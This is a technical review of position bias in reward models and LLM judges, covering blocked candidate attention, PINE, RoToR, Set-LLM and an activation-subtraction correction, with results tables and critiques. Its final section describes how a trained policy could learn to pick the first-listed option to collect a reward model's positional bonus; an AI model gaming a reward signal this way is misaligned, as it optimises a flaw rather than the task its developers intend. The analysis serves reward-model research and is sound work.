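With shuffling, agreement rewards and calibration, the network's input still contains information about the order of the candidates. Changing the attention step can remove that information. In an October 2026 preprint, Amit trained decision models with ordinary causal attention and with attention blocked between candidates. Blocking cut the flip rate from between 7 and 18% to about 1% or less, and accuracy on the main test did not fall. However, the model can no longer compare candidates directly. PINE, which Wang and colleagues based on their analysis of causal attention, still allows direct comparison but needs more computation.

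### How blocking removes the effect of order

Amit's decision models read a description of a situation, a question and a list of possible actions. They score each action, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An N-way reward model trained on labels of the best response has the same form.

The blocked version makes two changes to a causal transformer:

1. A mask limits each candidate's tokens to the shared prompt and the earlier tokens of the same candidate.
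2. A position reset numbers every candidate's tokens from the same starting point.

Suppose the prompt has 50 tokens, candidate A has 10 and candidate B has 20. Normally, A's tokens have positions 51 to 60 if A comes first and 71 to 80 if it comes second. After the reset, they have positions 51 to 60 in both cases. (The formula printed in the preprint restarts each candidate at 0, which overlaps with the prompt's own numbers. Order invariance requires only that the numbers don't depend on the slot.)

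The proof goes layer by layer. Before the first layer, a token's representation depends only on the token itself. Attention then combines it with tokens from the prompt and from its own candidate, at distances that are the same in every slot. The first layer's output for that token therefore doesn't depend on the order of the candidates. The same reasoning applies to every later layer, so each candidate gets the same score in any order.

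The proof needs both the mask and the reset, because without the reset later candidates are still further from the prompt, and without the mask they can still attend to earlier candidates.

This design is mathematically a single-response reward model. *DuoLM* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mask in a system that recommends books and video games. (These are not the Wu and colleagues who analysed causal attention.) The paper shows that, in exact arithmetic, each candidate gets the same score as if the model had read it alone. The softmax makes each candidate's probability depend on the other candidates, but it does not change the ranking or the differences between scores.

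With attention between candidates blocked, the only remaining advantage of joint scoring is that it saves computation. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and four responses of 300 tokens each, separate passes process 5,200 tokens, while one blocked pass processes 2,200, the same number as Yang and colleagues' reward model. The mask could also save some of the computation for attention, but Amit used standard software that computes the blocked entries anyway.

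### Rounding errors and slot labels

In practice, the invariance is not quite exact, because computers round. Moving a candidate can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and with rounding, the order can change the sum. Amit ran the networks in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two to three significant digits. If the hardware rounded after every addition, 256 + 1 + 1 would come to 256, but 1 + 1 + 256 would come to 258. The small differences accumulate over the layers.

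*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) proves order invariance for a related design and notes that guaranteeing it in practice requires higher numerical precision, which slows the model. In a reward model, rounding errors make scores vary slightly and irregularly with position, which matters only when two scores are almost equal.

The guarantee also fails if a candidate's text changes with its slot. In the preprint's example prompt, each action's opening tag contains a number. If that number depended on the slot, moving an action from first to third place would change its text, and the proof would no longer apply. Egressy and Stühmer removed the numbers from one dataset's answer options for this reason. Developers of a reward model would likewise have to remove labels such as "Response A", or the model could still prefer one label over another.

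### Flip rates and accuracy in three models

Amit fine-tuned three language models, Gemma 3 1B, Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B, with each kind of attention. The data came from Open-Jev, a collection of decisions with listed options. Every model trained for two epochs with the same batch size and schedule, and Amit kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Amit trained each condition once.

The trained models then scored every test example in its original order and in five fixed permutations. The test sets had 5,000 examples for the two smaller models and 10,208 for the largest. Another 15,539 examples were out of distribution, meaning they differed in kind from the training data.

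In the table, the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct action. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Attention | Flip rate, test | Accuracy, test | Loss, test | Accuracy, out of distribution | Loss, out of distribution | Brier score, out of distribution |
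|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Causal | 8.30% | 84.38% | 0.335 | 80.44% | 0.640 | 0.291 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Blocked | 0.11% | 84.66% | 0.327 | 80.71% | 0.723 | 0.301 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Causal | 18.16% | 81.84% | 0.388 | 75.09% | 0.706 | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Blocked | 1.20% | 84.96% | 0.348 | 74.37% | 0.735 | 0.375 |
| Qwen3 4B | Causal | 7.19% | 91.05% | 0.208 | 83.43% | 0.738 | 0.258 |
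| Qwen3 4B | Blocked | 0.67% | 92.22% | 0.180 | 83.83% | 0.777 | 0.256 |

Blocking attention between candidates removed at least 90% of the flips in every model. The causal models' flip rates may understate how often order matters. A rate of 0.11% would be 5.5 of the 5,000 examples, so it is probably an average over the five permutations. The share of decisions that change in at least one of the five orders would then be higher. Decisions between two actions have only one other order, so some permutations may have repeated the original, making a flip impossible.

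On the main test, the blocked models did slightly better on every measure. The largest gain in accuracy was 3.1 points for Qwen3 1.7B, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 5.6. That interval accounts for the choice of test examples but not for variation between training runs. The causal Qwen3 1.7B model also scored 2.5 points below the causal version of Gemma 3 1B, a smaller model. Its training run may have been unlucky, in which case its flip rate of 18% would be unusually high too.

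On out-of-distribution data, causal attention had lower loss than blocked attention in all three models, a lower Brier score in two, and higher accuracy in one. For Qwen3 1.7B, none of these differences was statistically clear. Where the blocked models had similar accuracy but higher loss, they were probably more confident in their wrong answers. This would matter to a developer who uses the gap between two scores as a measure of certainty, but not to one who only wants the highest-scoring response.

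Amit doesn't explain the flips that remain under blocking. Rounding is the most likely cause, and results from another blocked model give some support for this. That model, a Qwen3 4B trained on 250,000 decisions from six sources, had a flip rate of 0.18% on validation data and 0.44% out of distribution. About three-quarters of the validation flips were on one source, examples of prompt injection in code repositories, where the model was also least accurate. Rounding should produce this pattern, since it can reverse only close decisions.

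### Which change does the work

An ablation on Gemma 3 1B tested the mask and the position reset separately.

| Mask | Position reset | Training permutations | Flip rate, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Not stated | 8.30% |
| No | Yes | Not stated | 12.16% |
| Yes | No | Not stated | 3.82% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes (implied) | 0.11% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.04% |

The mask alone removed a little over half of the flips. The rest must have come from position encoding, because the mask stopped candidates from attending to each other. Resetting the positions alone made the flipping worse and lowered accuracy to 79.64%.

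Egressy and Stühmer give an example with two prompts, one containing the facts "Paris is great" and "London is awful", and the other "Paris is awful" and "London is great". If both facts in a prompt use the same position numbers and every token can attend to every other, the two prompts contain the same words at the same positions, so the network cannot tell which adjective belongs to which city. Blocking attention between the facts solves the problem. Causal attention alone preserves some of the missing information, since earlier tokens can't attend to later ones, but the model still has to separate candidates whose tokens share the same numbers.

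The last row of the table shows that blocking works without shuffled training data. Amit reports that leaving out the permutations still changed out-of-distribution quality, and suggests that they affect optimization and coverage. That explanation is doubtful because reordering a training example's candidates and moving its label to match changes neither the loss nor the gradient in an order-invariant model, apart from rounding. The change more likely came from ordinary variation between training runs or, if the permutations were added to the data, from the extra copies of the examples. If it came from variation between runs, some of the differences between causal and blocked models could also be due to chance.

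### Whether the causal models were trained on shuffled candidates

The flip rates of 7 to 18% measure the position bias that remains after shuffling only if the causal models were trained on shuffled candidates, which is unconfirmed. Amit lists a blocked model "without permutation augmentation" as a separate variant, which implies that permutations were part of the standard recipe, but the preprint does not state this for the causal models.

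If they did train on permutations, the study is further evidence that shuffling leaves a considerable flip rate. J1's judges also changed their verdict on 37% of pairs after training on randomly ordered pairs. Two epochs would have covered at most two orders of each example, unless the data included several copies. More epochs might not have removed the flips either, because a causal model that scores three or more candidates at their own last tokens cannot be order-invariant and still compare them.

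If the causal models were trained only on the dataset's original order, the comparison shows that blocking works better than no intervention, but it doesn't test shuffling. In either case, the ablation can't measure the size of shuffling's effect, because it doesn't compare causal models trained with and without permutations.

### PINE: comparison in both directions without retraining

Wang and colleagues designed PINE for existing language models, with no further training. Inside each response, attention stays causal, but every response can attend to all the others. This raises a difficulty. During its original training, a language model only ever looked back at earlier text, so the text that it looks at should have lower position numbers. PINE therefore numbers the responses afresh for each response that is collecting information:

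1. Measure how strongly its tokens attend to each other response, with position encoding switched off.
2. Divide by the length of that other response to get an importance score.
3. Put the response itself last and the others before it, with the most important one nearest.
4. Compute attention with these position numbers.

Suppose B's importance to A is 0.3 and C's is 0.1. The order for A is then C, B, A. If C is more important to B than A is, the order for B is A, C, B. The method repeats this calculation in every layer and attention head, and ranks the responses in the same way for the tokens of the verdict. The division in step 2 matters because long responses otherwise receive more attention. When Wang and colleagues left it out in early tests, position bias turned into length bias.

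The proof again goes layer by layer. The importance scores depend on the content of the responses but not on their input order, so the position numbers and the layer's output don't depend on that order either. This holds only if PINE is applied to every layer and head. As with blocking, any labels have to move with the responses.

The proof also assumes that no two importance scores are equal. *RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn et al., 2025) found that ties are common in BF16, because attention without position encoding produces a narrow range of values. With 30 documents, only 17.3 scores were distinct on average. The input order may then decide between tied documents, which brings back the dependence that PINE is meant to remove. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy with PINE still varied between 53.7% and 54.8% depending on where the document with the answer was in the list, compared with 51.5%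 to 55.6% for the unmodified model. Ties are less likely with only two responses.

### PINE's gains on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues tested PINE on prompted judges using RewardBench pairs. The gains were largest on the benchmark's reasoning set, which covers maths and code. The table gives accuracy on that set with the better response always first, always second, and in random order, and then with PINE. The table also includes the midpoint of the two fixed orders, which is not in their results.

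| Judge | Better response first | Better response second | Midpoint | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat | 43.3% | 57.2% | 50.3% | 48.4% | 60.1% |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | 42.8% | 62.3% | 52.6% | 54.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 62.1% | 54.3% | 58.2% | 59.3% | 63.0% |
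| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| Qwen1.5-110B-Chat | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |

PINE raised accuracy by 7.1 points on average compared with random order, but that baseline looks too low. Accuracy in random order should be close to the midpoint between the accuracies in the two fixed orders, yet for four of the nine judges it is below both. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gap from the midpoint is 8 points, which is very unlikely to be chance on well over a thousand pairs, so something else must have differed between the runs. Measured from the midpoint, PINE's average gain is about 3.5 points, and Qwen1.5-72B-Chat loses nearly 7.

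On the full benchmark, the gains over random order were mostly between 1 and 3 points. They were smaller than on the reasoning set, perhaps because maths and code more often require a judge to check one solution against the other. That explanation would be consistent with the two-way attention, but the unreliable baseline makes it hard to tell whether it is right.

PINE's code, which was not optimised for speed, took about twice as long as ordinary inference on pairs and about eight times as long with 20 documents. For pairs, judging in both orders is a simpler remedy and takes about the same time. Wang and colleagues compared the two remedies on the reasoning set, and PINE scored higher with both judges, with 73.4% against 69.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 63.0% against 58.2% for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. On the full benchmark, PINE led by less than one point. The Llama result for judging in both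 orders is again odd, because picking at random between the verdicts from the two orders should give about 73%.

PINE's advantage over judging in every order is clearer with long lists, and Yoon and colleagues reduced the computation further with RoToR. This method sorts the candidates once, for example alphabetically, and rotates the sorted list so that each candidate comes last when the model computes attention for that candidate's tokens. RoToR needs no importance scores, produces ties only between identical texts, and took 43% less time than PINE with 30 documents.

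With RoToR, as with other sorting methods, the network can still favour a position in the sorted list. Reversing the alphabetical order lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by about 1.5 points with 30 documents.

### What blocking gives up

A blocked model that scores each candidate at its own last token can't use one response to judge another. PINE has no such restriction.

Blocking attention without retraining performs much worse than PINE. Parallel Context Windows, an earlier method of this kind, masks attention between candidates and gives them all the same positions, as Amit does, but in an unmodified language model. Wang and colleagues tested it on RewardBench's reasoning set and measured 56.5% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 53.4% with Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, each below the same model's ordinary result with candidates in random order.

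Blocking attention between candidates reduces accuracy more as the number of candidates grows. Yoon and colleagues tested another version, Set-Based Prompting, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The position of the document with the answer had no effect on accuracy, but the model answered only 42.5% of questions correctly with 10 documents and 14.1% with 30. The unmodified model answered over 50% correctly in every case.

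These failures probably happened mainly because the model had never seen such inputs in training, so they don't show that comparison between candidates is essential. In both methods, the model could still compare candidates, because the tokens written after the list can attend to all of them. Amit's blocked models were trained on such inputs, and they lost no accuracy on the main test even though they had no way to compare candidates.

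It is unclear how far that result carries over to reward models. In many of these decisions, the situation determines the right action regardless of the other options. For example, a robot's position and goal determine whether it should move north. Annotators' preferences between two competent essays may depend more on a direct comparison. Joint scoring improved average accuracy in Yang and colleagues' reward models, although their comparison also changed the training loss.

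The causal baseline is also a weak test of whether comparing candidates helps, because only the last candidate can draw on all the others. Errors due to order may have cancelled part of the benefit of comparison. Amit reports that causal attention did better on some decisions with two candidates and on some with many, and accepts that it may help when the right choice depends on explicit comparison. No version was trained with two-way attention between candidates, which would have been a fairer test.

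The study also includes another invariant design, a dual encoder, which processes the prompt and each candidate separately. Its flip rate was zero, but it reached only 65.68% accuracy. This is weak evidence that processing candidates separately lowers accuracy, because the dual encoder's language model was frozen and it was trained with a different loss.

In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer offer a compromise between blocking and PINE. Their model blocks attention between answer options and restarts the position numbers, but it produces the answer after the whole list, where it can draw on every option. It also drops causal attention within the prompt. They fine-tuned five language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four multiple-choice benchmarks and tested up to 24 orders of each question. They report that the modified models matched or beat the originals when the options were in random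 order, and did much better when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right in every order. The paper was peer reviewed and appeared at NeurIPS 2025, but it also does not test a reward model trained on preferences.

Adapting this design to a generative reward model would require another way to identify the winner. Multiple-choice options are short, so the model can answer with the option's own text. Repeating a long response is impractical, and "the first response" has no meaning for a network without access to the order. The developer could give each response a random name that stays with it when the order changes, but the model might then prefer certain names. Shuffling the names during training would penalise that preference but, as with positions, might not remove it.

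## Reward models that score one response: bias from the order of options inside the text

Amit's blocked models and single-response reward models give each candidate the score it would get alone, so they can't favour a response because of its place among the others. But they can still be biased by the order of items inside the text, such as the options of a multiple-choice question, and shuffling the responses during training can't remove this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found it in all five single-response reward models they tested. Editing the models' activations removed much of the bias from the oldest model but only about a tenth of it from the four newer ones.

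### Separate passes and the list in the prompt

Suppose a user asks which planet is the largest and lists Mars, Jupiter, Venus and Earth as options. A single-response reward model scores each of the four answers in a separate pass, so the order in which they are scored can't matter, but every pass includes the prompt with the same list. When the model processes the answer "Jupiter", it can attend to the list and detect that Jupiter was the second option. If training has linked early options with good answers, "Jupiter" will score higher when it is listed first.

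The final step of the network shows how this can happen. In most single-response reward models, the score is a linear function of h, the hidden state at the last token. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for analysing reward models, writes it as

r = w · h + b

Here w is a fixed vector of weights and b is a constant (not the position bonus of earlier sections). If part of h encodes the option's place in the list, that part changes the score unless it is perpendicular to w.

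The order of score options can also bias a judge. Xu and colleagues studied prompted judges that read one response and chose from a list of score options. In a statistical model of the judges' choices, the effect of position had a spread of 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.52 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B. The larger Gemma model had the stronger bias, so using a larger model does not reliably reduce it.

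### Moving the correct option

Fein and colleagues tested three reward models from the Skywork family, which share a training pipeline but have different base models. They also tested one from AllenAI and an older, DeBERTa-based one from OpenAssistant. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school maths), MMLU (knowledge of many subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with plausible wrong answers) and BigBench (varied reasoning tasks).

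In the multiple-choice test, the correct answer was in position A for every question, then in B, C and D, and accuracy was measured each time. In the free-form test, the prompt named the four options in a sentence, without letters, and the correct one came either first or last. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions in the multiple-choice test (MC) and the accuracy gap between first and last place in the free-form test (FF), both in percentage points.

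| Reward model | GSM8K, MC | MMLU, MC | PlausibleQA, MC | BigBench, MC | GSM8K, FF | MMLU, FF | PlausibleQA, FF | BigBench, FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 15.0 | 26.7 | 19.8 | 37.2 | 19.1 | 12.8 | 24.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 1.4 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 9.5 | 21.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 6.1 | 18.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
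| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 24.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

Fein and colleagues summarise the bias as deviations of 2 to 28% across positions, which matches the multiple-choice columns apart from two values below 2. These are standard deviations, and with four positions the gap between the best and worst is always at least 1.7 times as large. On GSM8K, DeBERTa's accuracy must therefore have differed by at least 48 points between its best and worst positions, and Skywork-Llama-8B's by at least 13. Skywork-Llama-8B was the most accurate of the five on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, so a high benchmark score doesn't rule out this bias.

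DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option, while the other four models favoured the first option over the last. DeBERTa is the only one without causal attention, which may explain the difference in direction. The size of its bias probably has more to do with its low accuracy. It scored 26.4% on RewardBench 2, where guessing among four responses would score about 25%. When a model barely separates right from wrong answers, the margins between their scores are small, and a position bonus decides many of its choices. Small margins may also explain why Fein and colleagues found larger effects on grade-school maths than elsewhere, since these models can't write out a calculation before scoring an answer.

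The multiple-choice test can't separate a preference for a position from a preference for its letter. This limitation is noted in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), which moved correct answers in the same way for ordinary language models. Letters do matter when language models write their own multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), removing the letters shifted the correct answers towards first place instead of spreading them evenly. Fein and colleagues' free-form test has no letters, so the gaps there come from the order of the options.

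Both measures are averages, and Fein and colleagues don't report how often the choice on an individual question changed. The gaps give only a minimum. DeBERTa must have switched between right and wrong on at least 37.2% of GSM8K questions in the free-form test. For Skywork-Llama-8B on BigBench, the minimum is zero, but the true figure could be much higher if changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

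### Subtracting the position direction

To reduce the bias, Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in the hidden states that encodes position and removed it. For two positions, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the reward model on correct answers whose option is listed first, then on correct answers whose option is listed last. Record the final-layer hidden state at the last token each time.
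2. Average the hidden states for each placement and subtract one average from the other.
3. Divide the difference by its length. The result, p, is a direction of length 1.
4. For every response scored from then on, subtract the part of its hidden state that lies along p, then compute the score as usual.

In symbols, with μ for the average hidden state of each placement:

p = (μ_first − μ_last) / |μ_first − μ_last|

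h_new = h − α (p · h) p

The factor α sets how much of the component is subtracted. For position it was 1, which removes the whole component. With four lettered positions, the averages can differ in up to three independent directions, so one p isn't enough. Fein and colleagues used several directions, made them perpendicular to one another, and subtracted the component along each. The model's weights don't change.

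As an invented example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the averages are (5, 5) for correct answers listed first and (2, 1) for correct answers listed last. The difference is (3, 4) and its length is 5, so p is (0.6, 0.8). The score is the first number plus half the second.

| Answer | Place in the list | Hidden state | Score | Hidden state after subtraction | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
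| Right | First | (5, 5) | 7.5 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.5 |
| Right | Last | (2, 1) | 2.5 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.5 |
| Wrong | First | (4.2, 5.6) | 7.0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Wrong | Last | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

For the right answer in the first row, p · h is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) from (5, 5) leaves (0.8, −0.6). Before the subtraction, the right answer wins by 5.5 points when it comes first and loses by 4.5 when it comes last. After the subtraction, it wins by 0.5 points in both positions.

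The subtraction works perfectly in the example because moving an option shifts every hidden state by the same amount. In general, it guarantees only that the two average hidden states are equal along p, so the average score no longer depends on placement for the answers used to compute p. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) draws a stronger conclusion from a theorem in *LEACE* (2023), a work on erasing concepts from activations. If removing a single direction leaves a linear model unable to tell two groups apart, that direction must be the difference of their means.

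Scores on individual questions can still be unequal when the averages are equal. If first place adds 0.5 to the score on maths questions and subtracts 0.5 on history questions, the two effects cancel in the averages, and the correction removes neither. Shuffling also has trouble with this kind of bias, but for a different reason, since the shuffled loss does penalise it. The correction also depends only on correct answers, while the reward model's choice depends on the scores of the wrong options too, and the hidden states of those options may shift differently.

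### How much bias the subtraction removed

The next table gives averages over the four question sets before and after the subtraction, and the number of sets on which the bias changed significantly.

| Reward model | MC, average deviation | MC, significant drops | FF, average gap | FF, significant drops | FF, significant rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 22.3 / 6.4 | 4 of 4 | 23.3 / 12.6 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
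| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 9.8 / 9.5 | 0 of 4 | 9.6 / 8.9 | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 5.4 / 4.4 | 2 of 4 | 5.8 / 4.4 | 1 of 4 | 0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 8.3 / 6.9 | 3 of 4 | 7.7 / 7.1 | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 4.5 / 4.6 | 0 of 4 | 7.3 / 6.0 | 1 of 4 | 0 |

DeBERTa improved the most. Its deviation on PlausibleQA fell from 26.7 to 2.7 points, and its free-form gap on GSM8K fell from 37.2 to 8.7. Its free-form gap on MMLU barely changed, from 19.1 to 18.2. Across the four newer models, the average bias fell by only 9% in the multiple-choice test and 13% in the free-form test. Skywork-Llama-8B still had a free-form gap of 19.1 points on GSM8K, down from 24.3. In two cases the gap grew significantly, from 3.3 to 5.5 points for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on MMLU and from 2.2 to 3.3 for AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA.

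Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't fully eliminate the bias. They write that the multiple-choice bias fell for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, but their own values for the separate question sets show no significant drop for that model and two significant drops for Skywork-Qwen-8B.

They class position bias as low-complexity, meaning that a linear correction can handle it, and support this with a second experiment. They used a linear classifier to predict the correct option's position from the hidden states. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, its score fell from 0.889 to 0.511 after they removed one direction, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet this model's multiple-choice bias hardly changed in the first experiment. The direction removed for the classifier differs slightly from the difference of means, so the two results don't contradict each other, but being able to erase position from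 the hidden states evidently doesn't ensure that its effect on the choice goes away. I would call position bias only partly linear in these models.

### The effect on other judgments

A correction that damaged the reward model's judgment elsewhere would be a poor trade, so Fein and colleagues also measured accuracy on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average score margin before | Average score margin after |
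|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.4% | 24.3% | 0.005 | −0.016 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8% | 69.9% | 3.65 | 3.52 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4% | 85.3% | 10.68 | 6.94 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8% | 79.1% | 2.81 | 2.76 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4% | 89.4% | 20.22 | 11.86 |

Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% according to the paper's summary, or to 69.6% if one averages the models' separate results. The statistical test checked only whether the loss was smaller than 5 points, which is a lenient standard, but the four newer models each lost at most 0.7 points.

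The score margins between chosen and rejected responses changed much more. Skywork-Llama-8B's shrank by 41% and Skywork-Qwen-8B's by 35%. Fein and colleagues interpret narrower margins as a sign that the correction removed spurious influences on the score. This seems doubtful for position bias, because RewardBench 2 is a general benchmark and most of its prompts presumably contain no list of options. The direction p probably also carried some information about quality that the rest of the hidden state largely duplicated, which would explain why the ranking changed little. Picking the best of several responses depends only on the ranking. GRPO would cancel a uniform shrinkage when it standardizes the scores, but the shrinkage would affect a training method that weighs the raw reward against a fixed penalty.

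Benchmark accuracy also can't show how a policy trained on the corrected scores would behave. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that a successful correction and one that only shifts the policy towards another flaw can look identical on the data used to check them. In one experiment, a length penalty shortened a policy's responses but also made the policy overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy with the position correction, so it is unknown whether that correction has a similar side effect.

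### Shuffling responses and shuffling options

Shuffling the responses has no effect on a single-response reward model, because the two scores in the loss are the same in either order. A developer who chooses such a model to avoid position bias may find it less accurate than joint scoring, as it was on average in Yang and colleagues' tests. The developer also still has to check whether the order of options inside the text affects the score.

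Shuffling the options inside the prompt might correct this bias, but Fein and colleagues didn't test it because they trained no reward models. The developer would put the list in each training pair in a random order and change any option letters in the two responses to match. The earlier calculation for a first-position bonus would then apply to a bonus for the first-listed option. If the preferred response picks that option more often than the rejected one does, training rewards the bonus, and shuffling the list removes the incentive. Pairs with a list of options may be rare in general preference data, which would leave few samples to correct the bias. Some lists also can't be shuffled freely because their order matters, such as steps in a procedure or a list whose final option reads "all of the above".

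Bias from the order of options inside the text is a bigger problem in policy training than bias from the order of responses. Random order turns a bonus for the first response into noise, because the policy has no information about where its response will be placed. The list of options, however, is in the policy's prompt. If the reward model adds a bonus to any response that picks the first-listed option, the policy can learn to pick that option. Shuffling the lists in the prompts won't prevent this, because the bonus goes to whichever option is first.

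A safer approach is to correct the score before it reaches the policy. The developer could score each response under all four rotations of a four-option list and average the results. Each option then appears in each position once, which cancels any fixed bonus for a position. This requires four passes per response instead of one.
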